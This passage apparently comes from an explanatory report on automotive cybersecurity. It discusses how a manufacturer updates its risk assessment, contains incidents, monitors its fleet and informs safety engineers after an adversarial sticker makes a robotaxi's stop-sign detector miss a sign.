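The standard gives little guidance on what happens to the original TARA. Grimm, Lautenbach and colleagues (2023), in *Gap analysis of ISO/SAE 21434*, point out that UN Regulation No. 155 requires a process for keeping the risk assessment current, while the standard mentions only in a side note that threat scenarios can be updated. They propose that if the TARA already contains an attack path that uses the weakness, the team updates its feasibility and risk value. Otherwise, the team has overlooked a threat and has to add it. A manufacturer that never listed the sticker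 because it considered signs outside the item would have to add that threat.

A trained model fits this process only partly, because it has no faulty line of code to correct. The usual remedy for a detector is retraining, which can change how it responds to every other sign. The team then has to repeat its earlier tests, and the new model will have its own sensitivities. Grimm and colleagues would let a company close a case when the remaining risk is low enough, which is more realistic for a detector than requiring the weakness to be removed completely.

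An accident may also reveal the attack before anyone has read about the pattern. Grimm and colleagues criticize the standard for letting a company start incident handling only from within vulnerability management, although containing an attack may be more urgent than finding its cause. For the taxi, containment could mean removing the sticker and routing the fleet around the junction while engineers investigate.

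Fleet data could help find such a sticker. Grimm notes that most research on vehicle monitoring looks at network traffic, in which a misread sign may look normal. He adds the vehicle's physical situation to the data, since an attack may have physical causes and similar effects in many vehicles. If the cameras of several taxis missed the same mapped stop sign on the same day, that would be a good reason to inspect the sign.

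According to Grimm, developing an update may take months, so he proposes responses that the authorities approve in advance and the manufacturer activates over the air. His example is cutting a vehicle's internet connection, which would not help against a sticker. Lowering the taxi's speed limit at junctions would be more suitable.

### Passing findings to the safety engineers

Some findings also matter when no attacker is involved. If a sticker hides a stop sign from the detector, dirt, snow or graffiti might do the same. The security team should give the safety engineers the images, distances and light conditions in which the detector missed the sign. Under ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when a function performs inadequately without a fault, the engineers can look for natural conditions that trigger the same error. Under ISO/PAS 8800, which covers the safety of AI in road vehicles,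 they can review the training data and the requirements for the model.

Safety engineers should in turn report every retraining, because it may invalidate a cybersecurity claim. Grimm considers it particularly important for highly automated vehicles to analyse such performance gaps, security problems and failures together, but finds that too little research has done so.
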